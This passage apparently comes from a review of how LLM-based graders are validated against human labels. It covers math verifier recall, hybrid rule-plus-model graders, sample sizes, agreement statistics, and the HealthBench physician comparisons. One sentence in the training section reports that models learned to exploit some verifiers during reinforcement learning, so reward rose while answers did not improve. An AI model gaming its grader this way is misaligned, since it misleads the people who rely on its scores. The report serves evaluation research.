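Suggested labels probably sway people less when they judge correctness than when they label themes or emotions, which are much more a matter of opinion. Someone unsure whether a theme applies has little reason to overrule a plausible suggestion, but someone comparing 12 with 15 can see that the label "correct" is wrong. The estimate that VerifyBench's annotators caught at least 80% of Llama's errors is consistent with a smaller effect on correctness labels.

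*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that people accept wrong suggestions even on objective tasks. Its 2,784 participants checked emission figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Those who had to enter a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have been more accurate without them. VerifyBench at least made corrections easy, since annotators only had to change a checkbox.

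High agreement between annotators is hard to interpret when they have all seen the same label. VerifyBench accepted a label as final once the two annotators agreed, so if both overlooked the same mistake by Llama, the senior annotator had no disagreement to settle. VAR's two GPT-4o passes had the same weakness, but in VerifyBench the shared label makes the two people's errors alike.

A low rate of corrections is just as ambiguous. For *iWorld-Bench*, Fang, Lei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe 330,000 video clips and three other models judge whether each description was accurate. People then reviewed the 61,380 descriptions that the three models didn't all approve. They could see GPT-4o's description and the three verdicts, and they changed only 6.35%, or about 3,900. Yet at least two of the three models had rejected about 11,200 of the descriptions, so people must have kept GPT-4o's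 version in roughly two thirds of those cases or more. Either the models were too strict or the people were too lenient, and the only way to find out which is to have people judge a sample blind.

Fang and colleagues had people inspect 10,000 of the clips that all three models had approved, a kind of check that VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard left out. The reviewers found no errors. Taken at face value, this means that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 approved clips have such errors. But each description lists at least 15 objects, so finding no errors may also mean that the reviewers applied a loose standard.

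Annotators can get most of the benefit of a model's label without being anchored by it if they make their own judgment first. The annotators of *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about what a text reveals of its speaker, did this before seeing the model's judgment, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. The model still helped, for instance by catching an Italian remark about vegetarian food that the annotators had missed. If VerifyBench's annotators had worked in this order, their first verdicts would also have given a proper measure of how often they agreed with each other and with Llama.

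## GPT-4o as the only annotator, checked by people on a sample

People checked every label in the VerifyBench test set. It takes less human work to have one strong model label everything and people check only a sample. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, later revised and renamed *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They studied graders for mathematics, which developers use to train models as well as to score them, and asked how often the graders are wrong and how much this matters in training. They used GPT-4o's labels as the standard.

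### 8,000 labels and a human check

The questions come from four mathematics datasets (Math, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1), with 1,000 from each. Two Qwen2.5 models that reason briefly and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 that reason at length wrote 8,000 answers. GPT-4o labelled each answer once, whereas in VAR it made two passes. Its prompt contained the question, the reference answer and the response's final answer, with instructions to compare the two answers without solving the problem.

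Two volunteers then independently labelled a sample, following the same instructions. The sample had 200 answers in the first version of the paper and has 1,000 in the revised version. Of those 1,000, 200 come from WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions outside the 8,000.

| Dataset | κ, GPT-4o and people | F1 | Implied disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1–2% |
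| DeepscaleR | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1–2% |
| ORZ-Math | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1–2% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | about 4% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.91 | 0.95 | about 4% |
| Overall | 0.93 | 0.98 | 2–3% |

The last column is an estimate, because the paper reports κ and F1 but not raw agreement. Suppose people call a share p of the answers correct, GPT-4o disagrees with them on a share e, and the disagreements go equally often in each direction. Then

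1 − F1 = e / 2p

1 − κ = e / 2p(1 − p)

Dividing one equation by the other gives 1 − p, and e follows.

GPT-4o and people disagree on about 2% of the 800 sampled answers from the four mathematics datasets, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 3%. If the people were always right, between 100 and 260 of the 8,000 labels are wrong.

Enlarging the sample from 200 to 1,000 answers hardly changed κ or F1, but it made the estimates more precise. Five disagreements in 200 answers are compatible with a true disagreement rate of 1% to 6%, while 25 in 1,000 narrow that range to 1.7% to 3.7%.

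### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues used these labels to test three rule-based graders on answers by the larger DeepSeek model. Precision was about 99% or higher everywhere, but recall was lower:

| Grader | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

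The average recall of 86% that the paper highlights matches only the result for VERL, which mostly compares strings. The other two graders parse formulas and miss about half as many correct answers as VERL does. On the general science questions, recall is much lower for all three, between 35% and 58%.

One question in the study asks how many times the diagonals of a polygon with n sides cross. The reference is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the model answered n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, the same number written out. A program can match the two only if it recognizes the notation for a binomial coefficient. Another reference is π/4, and the model's answer was 45°. A program that drops the degree sign compares 0.785 with 45. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that Math-Verify also handles ranges with gaps and answers made up of several tuples badly. In the same examples, OpenAI's o3 accepted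 incomplete sets of solutions, so a more flexible grader can accept wrong answers.

Trivial formatting differences also cause many rejections. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is an error and nobody has to judge it. Four rule-based configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they are meant to support. For Math-Verify's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop at the end could be enough to cause a rejection. These are not error rates for real answers, where each kind of variant is more or less common than in the test.

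Xin also found an exception to the high precision of rules. One grader treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The share is lower in Huang and colleagues' data, where GPT-4o marked as correct roughly 7% to 24% of the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, depending on the dataset.

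### Why stronger models lose more

Math-Verify's recall averaged about 92% on answers by the two DeepSeek models. It was higher on answers by the weaker Qwen models, because those models solve fewer of the questions whose answers are hard to parse.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 questions have plain answers and 200 have complicated ones. The rules accept 98% of correct plain answers, 60% of correct complicated ones and no wrong answers. A weak model that solves 600 plain and 20 complicated questions has a true score of 62% and a measured score of 60%. A strong model that solves 780 plain and 170 complicated questions has a true score of 95% and a measured score of 86.6%. Although the same rules grade both models, the gap between them shrinks from 33 points to under 27.

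Errors in GPT-4o's labels make the recall figures less certain than they look. GPT-4o confirms nearly everything that the rules accept, so it probably disagrees with people mostly on answers that the rules reject, and those answers determine recall. On Skywork-OR1, people and GPT-4o differ on about 4% of all answers. Math-Verify's true recall there is about 93%, not 88%, if GPT-4o was too lenient in all of these cases, and about 83% if it was too strict in all of them. Having people label only answers that Math-Verify rejects would have narrowed this range for the same amount of work.

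### Rules first, then a model

A grader with high precision but limited recall can be paired with a second grader that rechecks its rejections. In the hybrid grader that Huang and colleagues built, Math-Verify checks every answer first, and a model judges only those that Math-Verify rejects. This also takes less computation than running the model on every answer. The table averages results over the four mathematics datasets.

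| Model added to Math-Verify | Recall, model alone | Recall, hybrid | Precision, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained for grading | 76.1% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model after training | 90.6% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 95.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| general-verifier, an existing trained verifier | 97.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

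The rules help the small untrained model most. Without them, it rejects almost a quarter of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues observed that small models overthink easy cases.

The hybrid accepts every answer that either part accepts, so adding a model can never reduce the number of wrong answers it accepts. Precision shows only part of this effect. If two thirds of the Skywork-OR1 answers are correct, which fits the published figures, Math-Verify alone accepts about 2% of the wrong answers and the hybrid with the untrained model accepts about 9%. Under the same assumption, adding the untrained model lowers balanced accuracy from 93% to 91%, even though recall rises, while adding general-verifier raises balanced accuracy to 97%. A hybrid is therefore a better grader than Math-Verify alone only if the added model is good enough on the hard cases.

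### Accuracy on the labelled set and results in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers the grader accepts. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different graders. The table shows each run's best result, as the average score on six mathematics benchmarks or the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

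| Grader during training | Trained on Skywork-OR1: mathematics | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified: GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid with general-verifier | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Hybrid with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Both hybrids have higher recall than Math-Verify, but only one led to better models. On DeepscaleR, the hybrid with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B reached 55.6, hardly more than the 55.0 of Math-Verify alone, while another hybrid reached 57.3. During training, models learned to exploit some of the verifiers, so their reward rose but their answers did not improve.

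The labelled set could not have revealed this, because its answers come from models that had never trained against the graders under test, whereas answers in a training run change in response to the grader. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B also had an advantage on the labelled set because it was trained on examples where its verdict matched GPT-4o's. Some of its higher score may therefore come from matching GPT-4o's labelling tendencies rather than from grading more accurately.

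Huang and colleagues noticed the problem because they had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The two volunteers had checked GPT-4o only on ordinary answers, so there is less evidence that its labels are correct on the odd answers from late in training. But the benchmark scores, which don't depend on those labels, also fell.

### What 52 items can rule out

Other teams have checked much smaller samples. In *D3-Gym* (2026), Moussa, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the output files of scientific programs were complete and plausible, which is a different task from comparing an answer with a reference. One of the researchers labelled 52 outputs, and GPT-5.2's labels matched on 48 (92%, κ = 0.85). With so few outputs, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 82% to 97%.

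In all four disagreements, GPT-5.2 rejected an output that the person accepted. Moussa and colleagues conclude that it is cautious and keeps poor outputs out of their dataset. But their figures imply that the person rejected only 21 or 22 of the 52 outputs. Even if GPT-5.2 accepted none of 22 bad outputs, its true acceptance rate for bad outputs could be as high as about 15%. It accepted 565 of the 1,263 outputs in the full set. If it accepted 15% of bad outputs and 87% of good ones, about 110 of the 565 would be bad. The real number is probably much smaller, but a sample of 52 is too small to rule out 110.

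Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, checked Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader on 400 short answers, which two people each labelled without seeing its verdicts. Agreement was 97.5% between the two people (κ = 0.95), 98.8% between the grader and annotator 1 (κ = 0.97), and 96.2% between the grader and annotator 2 (κ = 0.93). The intervals for the grader's agreement, about 97% to 99% with annotator 1 and 94% to 98% with annotator 2, are much narrower than with 52 items.

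Labels from a second annotator also show where the errors are. The percentages correspond to 10 disagreements between the two people, 5 between the grader and annotator 1, and 15 between the grader and annotator 2. Because there are only two possible labels, these counts imply that the grader agreed with annotator 1 in all 10 cases where the people disagreed, and disagreed with both people on 5 other answers (1.25%). Those 5 answers are the best evidence of grader error. The other 10 suggest that annotator 2 made slips or applied a different standard, and 6 of them are from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

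The same breakdown isn't possible for GPT-4o's 8,000 labels, because Huang and colleagues averaged its agreement with their two volunteers and gave no figure for agreement between the volunteers.

### How to draw the sample

A convenience sample may contain too many easy answers, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends drawing items at random within each condition of the study. Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers often use convenience samples and seldom justify the sample size.

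Random sampling finds few examples of rare types. Only 0.1% of the answers in the collection Xin used are sets or intervals, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average and none in 37% of cases. Xin had to create answers of this type to test them. Math-Verify's default configuration rejected 37.5% of correct rewrites of sets (634 rewrites, confidence interval 34% to 41%), a problem that an ordinary validation sample would almost certainly have missed.

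The sample should include extra items of the hard types for a similar reason. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of research integrity, three annotators labelled 200 responses for each of five ways of phrasing a request. Agreement among people, and between people and graders, was lowest for requests with a hidden purpose, which an overall figure would not have shown.

Kim calculates how to divide human labels between groups of answers when the goal is an accurate overall score. In one example with two groups of 500 answers, the grader's ratings explain 80% of the variation in people's ratings in the easy group and 30% in the hard one. Combined with the grader's ratings, 33 human ratings from the easy group and 61 from the hard one give a score as precise as 200 human ratings alone would. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 human ratings instead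 of 94, so the saving is small. The stronger reason to oversample hard groups is to learn how well the grader does on each of them.

Oversampling also requires weighting the results. Chauhan and colleagues sampled equal numbers of answers the grader had accepted and rejected. On HotpotQA, the grader and annotator 2 disagreed on 7 of 80 answers, or about 9%. The grader accepts 93% of all HotpotQA answers. If the 7 disagreements were all among accepted answers, agreement on ordinary HotpotQA answers would be about 84%. If they were all among rejected answers, it would be about 99%. The published tables break agreement down by dataset and by answering model, but not by the grader's verdict.

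The sample also limits how precisely one can correct a score for the grader's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the confidence interval for the corrected score. If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and gives a model a score of 70%, the corrected score is 67%. If people labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate the two rates, the 95% interval is about 16 points wide, however many answers the grader labels. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 540 human labels.

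In the paper's own example, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the grader in that example gives the model a score of 30%, which is the same as the rate at which it accepts wrong answers. The corrected score is therefore 0, and the half of the interval that would fall below zero is cut off.

The results of one human check may not hold for every model, either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers report the size and design of the human sample and justify using the same error rates for several models. Math-Verify's lower recall on answers by stronger models is a good reason for that advice.

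### Labels finalized after discussion

All these calculations assume that people labelled independently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which people did so only at first. Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses according to whether the model agreed with a user when it shouldn't have. They then discussed the cases they disagreed on and finalized their labels, each keeping their own verdict where they couldn't reach consensus. The final labels agree on 93.7% of pairwise comparisons, but the researchers state that this figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

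Discussion can raise agreement a lot. Suppose two people label 300 items and disagree on 45, so they agree on 85%. If they settle 25 of those disagreements by talking, their agreement rises to 93%. Some of the 25 were mistakes that the discussion corrected. On others, one person may have given way, and a new annotator working alone would still disagree with them. The higher figure therefore makes the task look better defined than it is.

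It also sets an unfair standard for the grader, which took no part in the discussion. The grader matched the majority final label on 275 of 299 items, or 92%, with an interval from 88% to 95%. That is slightly below the 93.7% agreement among the people, but it might have been above their agreement before the discussion. In all 24 disagreements the grader flagged a response that the majority did not, so it is stricter than people under either comparison.

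Final labels can still be a better standard for judging the grader than people's initial labels, because people have reconsidered the difficult cases. Disagreements in the final labels also show which cases remain difficult. The grader matched the majority on 93% of the items where the final labels were unanimous, but on only 22 of the 28 (79%) where they split two to one. With so few split items, the interval for the 79% runs from about 60% to 90%.

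Researchers can have both benefits if they save the labels people gave before the discussion. They can then use those labels to measure independent agreement and compare the grader against the final ones.

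## Judge's Verdict and HealthBench: grading where people disagree with each other

The checks described so far treat people's labels as the standard and count every departure from them as the grader's error. This works well when people nearly always agree. When they often disagree, no grader can match all of them, and a low score may be due to disagreement among people as much as to the grader.

Two benchmarks from 2025, *Judge's Verdict* and OpenAI's HealthBench, compare a grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. This comparison is useful, but it can make a grader look better than it is. The majority label from several annotators is usually more accurate than any one annotator's labels, so a grader can agree with the majority more often than two annotators agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

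### Correlation and agreement in Judge's Verdict

For *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets on topics such as technical support and company documents. Three annotators compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for answers that covered part of what the question asked. Fifty-four models then graded the same answers. Each model graded every answer twice, once with the answer before the reference and once after it, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

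A grader had to pass two tests. In the first, its scores had to correlate at 0.80 or higher with the average of the three annotators' scores, and 36 of the 54 models passed.

Correlation measures whether a grader's scores rise and fall with people's, not whether they are equal. Suppose people use the scores 1 to 4 equally often on a five-point scale, and a grader always gives one point more. The correlation is 1, but the grader never gives the same score as a person, and κ is −0.23. Weighted versions of κ hide much of this shift because they give partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, κ would be 0.71. The problem mostly disappears when there are only two labels, because correlation and κ are then nearly equal.

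*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case from Bloomberg Law, where people and six models rated output from legal research systems on a scale from 1 to 4. LLaMA2-70B's ratings had the second-highest rank correlation with people's, 0.68, close to GPT-4o's 0.73. But LLaMA2-70B gave the same rating as people on only 26% of items (κ = 0.07), about as often as random guessing would, compared with 56% for GPT-4o (κ = 0.35).

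Han and colleagues' data show no such gap. Of the 36 graders with a high enough correlation, 27 also passed the second test, which uses κ. A correlation cut-off of 0.825 alone would have selected the same 27. The original threshold of 0.80 was low. If annotators' scores correlate with each other at 0.80, a fourth annotator of the same quality would correlate at about 0.86 with the average of the other three, because averaging removes some of the random error.

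### Setting κ against the range among people

The average κ between two of the three annotators is 0.801. The second test averages a grader's κ with each annotator and expresses the result relative to the people:

z = (κ of the grader − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of κ among the people. Han and colleagues call a grader "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They found 23 human-like models and four super-consistent ones.

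| Grader | Correlation | κ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.798 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.800 | 0.730 | −2.73 |

The z-scores warrant some caution because σ is the standard deviation of only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. The published scores also don't follow from the published formula. Llama 3.1 70B has a κ below 0.801 but a positive z, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same κ but very different z-scores. The human mean and spread evidently change with the grader being tested, as the paper's text suggests, although the formula includes only pairs of people.

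Han and colleagues offer two explanations for a grader agreeing with people more than they agree with each other, and don't choose between them. The grader may find the right verdict more reliably than any one person, or it may follow the most common view and miss subtleties that lead people to differ for good reasons. They suggest human-like graders for tasks such as content moderation, where differences of opinion matter, and super-consistent ones for tasks such as standardized testing.

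The four graders differ so little from people that neither explanation may be needed. Their κ values range from 0.804 to 0.813, at most 0.012 above the average among people, and each has a standard error of roughly 0.01 because it is based on 1,994 answers. With a cut-off for z of 1.5 instead of 1, no grader would count as super-consistent.

### Why a majority is easier to match than one person

Suppose three annotators label answers as correct or incorrect, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

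0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%

The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 · 0.85² · 0.15 = 93.9%

A perfect grader matches one person on 85% of answers, because that is how often the person is right. It matches the majority on 93.9%. The table adds some less accurate graders, whose errors are also independent of the people's.

| The grader is right on | It matches one person on | It matches the majority on |
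|---|---|---|
| 78% | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 93.9% |

A grader exactly as accurate as one annotator matches the majority on 80.7% of answers, six percentage points more than two annotators match each other. A grader that is right only 78% of the time matches the majority as often as two annotators agree, though it makes almost 50% more errors than one annotator does.

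The opposite mistake is to compare the grader with how often each annotator matches a majority that includes their own vote. That figure is 87.3% in this example, so a grader as good as the annotators would look more than six points worse.

If two labellers' errors are independent and both labels are equally common, the κ between them is the product of each one's κ with the truth. In the example, two people have a κ of 0.49 with each other, and a perfect grader has a κ of 0.70, the square root of 0.49, with one person. Annotators in *Judge's Verdict* have a κ of 0.801 with each other, so a perfect grader would have a κ of very roughly 0.9 with each of them. The best model's κ of 0.813 is much closer to what another good annotator would get than to a perfect grader's.

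All this changes if people share errors. Suppose all three annotators make the same mistake on 10% of answers and err independently on the rest, so that each is still right on 85% of all answers. Any two of them then agree on 90.6% of answers, while a perfect grader still matches each of them on only 85%, so a grader that makes the same mistakes as the people would look better than a perfect one.

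*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the gap between a majority and individuals. A model labelled transcripts in which two AI agents, each with half of the information, tried to solve a puzzle together. It gave each transcript four yes-or-no labels, such as whether every claim was grounded in something an agent had seen. Four experts labelled 100 of the transcripts without seeing the model's labels. The last column below is this report's estimate, not the paper's, of the κ that one more expert of the same quality would have with the majority, assuming that errors are independent, both labels are equally common and ties are broken at random.

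| Label | κ among experts | κ, model and majority | Expected κ, one more expert and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims are grounded | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| An agent asked its partner for facts | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| The agents combined their information | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| An agent rechecked the solution | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.71 and 0.40 to the majority vote, which evens out differences in how strict the experts are. By this estimate, voting accounts for about 0.12 of the gap, and the rest suggests that the model applied this label more reliably than a typical expert. In the next two rows, the model's κ with the majority is again higher than the experts' κ with each other, but one more expert would probably have agreed with the majority more than the model did. With 100 transcripts, each κ could be off by about 0.14 in either direction.

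### The alternative annotator test

A fairer comparison measures the grader and a person against the same other people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test of whether a model may replace human annotators:

1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, typically 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one annotator aside. For each item, the model's score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model. The annotator's score is the share who gave the same label as the annotator.
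3. ρ_model is the share of items on which the model's score is at least as high as the annotator's, and ρ_person is the share on which the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether ρ_model is greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is a margin in the model's favour. With fewer than 30 items, a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution takes its place.
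5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects the results for the number of tests.
6. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the model wins. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose a model and one annotator tie on 80 of 100 items, the model is closer to the other people on 12, and the annotator is closer on 8. Then ρ_model is 0.92, ρ_person is 0.88, and ρ_person − ρ_model is −0.04. If the margin ε is 0.2, the difference is 0.24 below it, which is more than five standard errors, so the model wins against this annotator.

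The margin reflects the lower cost of model labels. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. These margins are generous. In the example with three annotators who are each right 85% of the time, a model that is right on a share a of the answers has

ρ_person − ρ_model = 0.70 · (0.85 − a)

With enough items, a model therefore passes at ε = 0.2 if it is right more than about 56% of the time, which is barely above chance. At ε = 0.1, it must be right about 71% of the time. With 100 items and ε = 0.2, a model that is right about 72% of the time has roughly an even chance of passing, although it makes almost twice as many errors as an expert. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3, so the choice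 of margin often decides the result. They ask researchers to justify that choice based on the consequences of a wrong label.

The test also assumes that the remaining annotators' labels closely approximate the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under this scoring always predicts the majority label, so a model loses points when it is right and most annotators are wrong.

A grader can also pass because the labels are skewed. If 90% of answers are correct and each annotator is right 85% of the time, a grader that accepts every answer is right more often than the annotators and will pass. Something similar happened when people and models rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model that passed, a small one from Mistral, gave similarly skewed scores. For such cases, Calderon and colleagues propose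 weighting the items so that rare labels count for more.

Each annotator must also label enough items to be tested separately. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, which was too few for the winning rate to be informative, so the study reported only how often the model did at least as well as the annotator it was compared with.

A model can fail the test because people disagree with each other, so failing doesn't prove that the model is worse than the annotators. In the original experiments, none of the six models passed on MT-Bench without examples to learn from, even with a margin of 0.2. GPT-4o chose the majority label on 68% of comparisons but won against none of the three annotators. Each comparison had only about two human labels, so setting one annotator aside usually left a single person as the standard. People agree only moderately on MT-Bench, and Calderon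 and colleagues note that inconsistent annotators make a pass unlikely.

A pass is less convincing when it is the best of many attempts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of the 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of the 5,787 attempts did. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some probably passed by luck, and only a new sample of answers could show which.

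*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how much Krippendorff's α falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so the allowed increase is smaller when people agree closely. In the three-annotator example, a model would need about 80% accuracy to pass, a much stricter standard than the original test's. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of model-dataset combinations passed with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and 47% passed when each model used its best prompt.

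### Physicians and the model grader in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the comparison to a field where experts often disagree. Physicians wrote criteria for judging a model's answers in health conversations, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to a doctor or asks for missing information. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. A model grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and those points determine its score.

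OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and nearly all cases were judged by two physicians.

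GPT-4.1, the grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common label. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. OpenAI concluded that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

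The physicians did not agree with each other very well. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases and gave the verdict "met" 77% of the time, which implies a κ of only about 0.36 between two physicians and a macro F1 of about 0.68.

Disagreement among physicians limits how high any grader can score, but the limit is higher than GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709. When two physicians disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so its macro F1 can't exceed about 0.86. Two physicians can also agree on a wrong verdict, so a more realistic limit is about 0.80, the score a grader that was always right would get if physicians' errors are independent. GPT-4.1 is about as good as one more physician by this measure. That leaves room for a better grader, although Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the model's score probably reflects the physicians' disagreement and not a weakness of the model.

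Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the sources of disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and excluding seven outliers' votes barely changed the disagreement rate. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician. But their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that both physicians recognized. Given how often two physicians disagree, disagreement probably accounts for about 60% of the variance.

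### Later checks of health graders

Studies from 2026 suggest that a health grader's overall figure can hide large differences between tasks and criteria. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared general models with physicians on five tasks. On one set of cases, Claude matched physicians' scores 82% of the time, while physicians matched each other 77% of the time. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 matched physicians' scores 28% to 30% of the time, and Gemini matched them 68% of the time. No model reached the physicians' level on all five tasks.

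In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 and a panel of physicians agreed much more on negative criteria than on positive ones. Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected coefficient less sensitive than κ to skewed labels, was 0.92 and 0.77 respectively. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five graders with clinicians in which even the best grader reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the graders into a jury helped little. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends validating a grader separately on each criterion.

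*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) found 95.4% raw agreement between GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators on 3,864 items. All the items concerned answers by one model, GLM-5, so the grader may do better or worse on other models' answers.

Whether a model grader looks lenient can depend on which clinician it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged whether 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately. The stricter clinician approved 52% of them, and four model graders approved 14 to 32 percentage points more. The evidence that the graders were lenient was weaker when they were compared with the other clinician. Adding graders did not correct the leniency, because all four erred in the same direction relative to the stricter clinician.

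*ClinConsensus* (2026) has a useful design for such cases. It collects labels from two separate groups of physicians, measures their agreement, and compares the grader with each group. This would make it easy to spot a grader that matches one group much better than the other.

### Disagreement as noise and as information

People may disagree because some of them make mistakes. On this view, each answer has a right label, and researchers should remove the mistakes with clearer guidelines, adjudication or more annotators. In the example with annotators who are right 85% of the time, a majority vote of three is right on 93.9% of answers and a majority vote of five on 97.3%. Agreement between people then limits how precisely a study can measure a grader, but not how good the grader can be.

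Disagreement may also show that a question has no single answer. Suppose 60% of qualified annotators would accept an answer and 40% would reject it, each for good reasons. A panel of three, deciding by majority, would accept it 65% of the time, and two such panels would reach the same verdict only 54% of the time. A much larger panel would nearly always accept the answer, but that would show only which view is more common. Researchers who take this view prefer to keep the whole distribution of labels, so that a grader that sides with a large minority isn't simply counted as wrong.

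The right view depends partly on what the labels are for. Omar and colleagues designed their test for the common case where each item needs one label and the aim is to capture what annotators have in common. They warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test separately within each group whose views matter.

Missing information may be another cause of disagreement in HealthBench. Physicians had separately classified some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% when there was none. So medical uncertainty alone didn't make physicians disagree more, perhaps because they could agree that an answer should acknowledge it. Adding the missing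 details to a question might therefore reduce disagreement more than adding annotators would. But this classification explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the variation still has no known cause.

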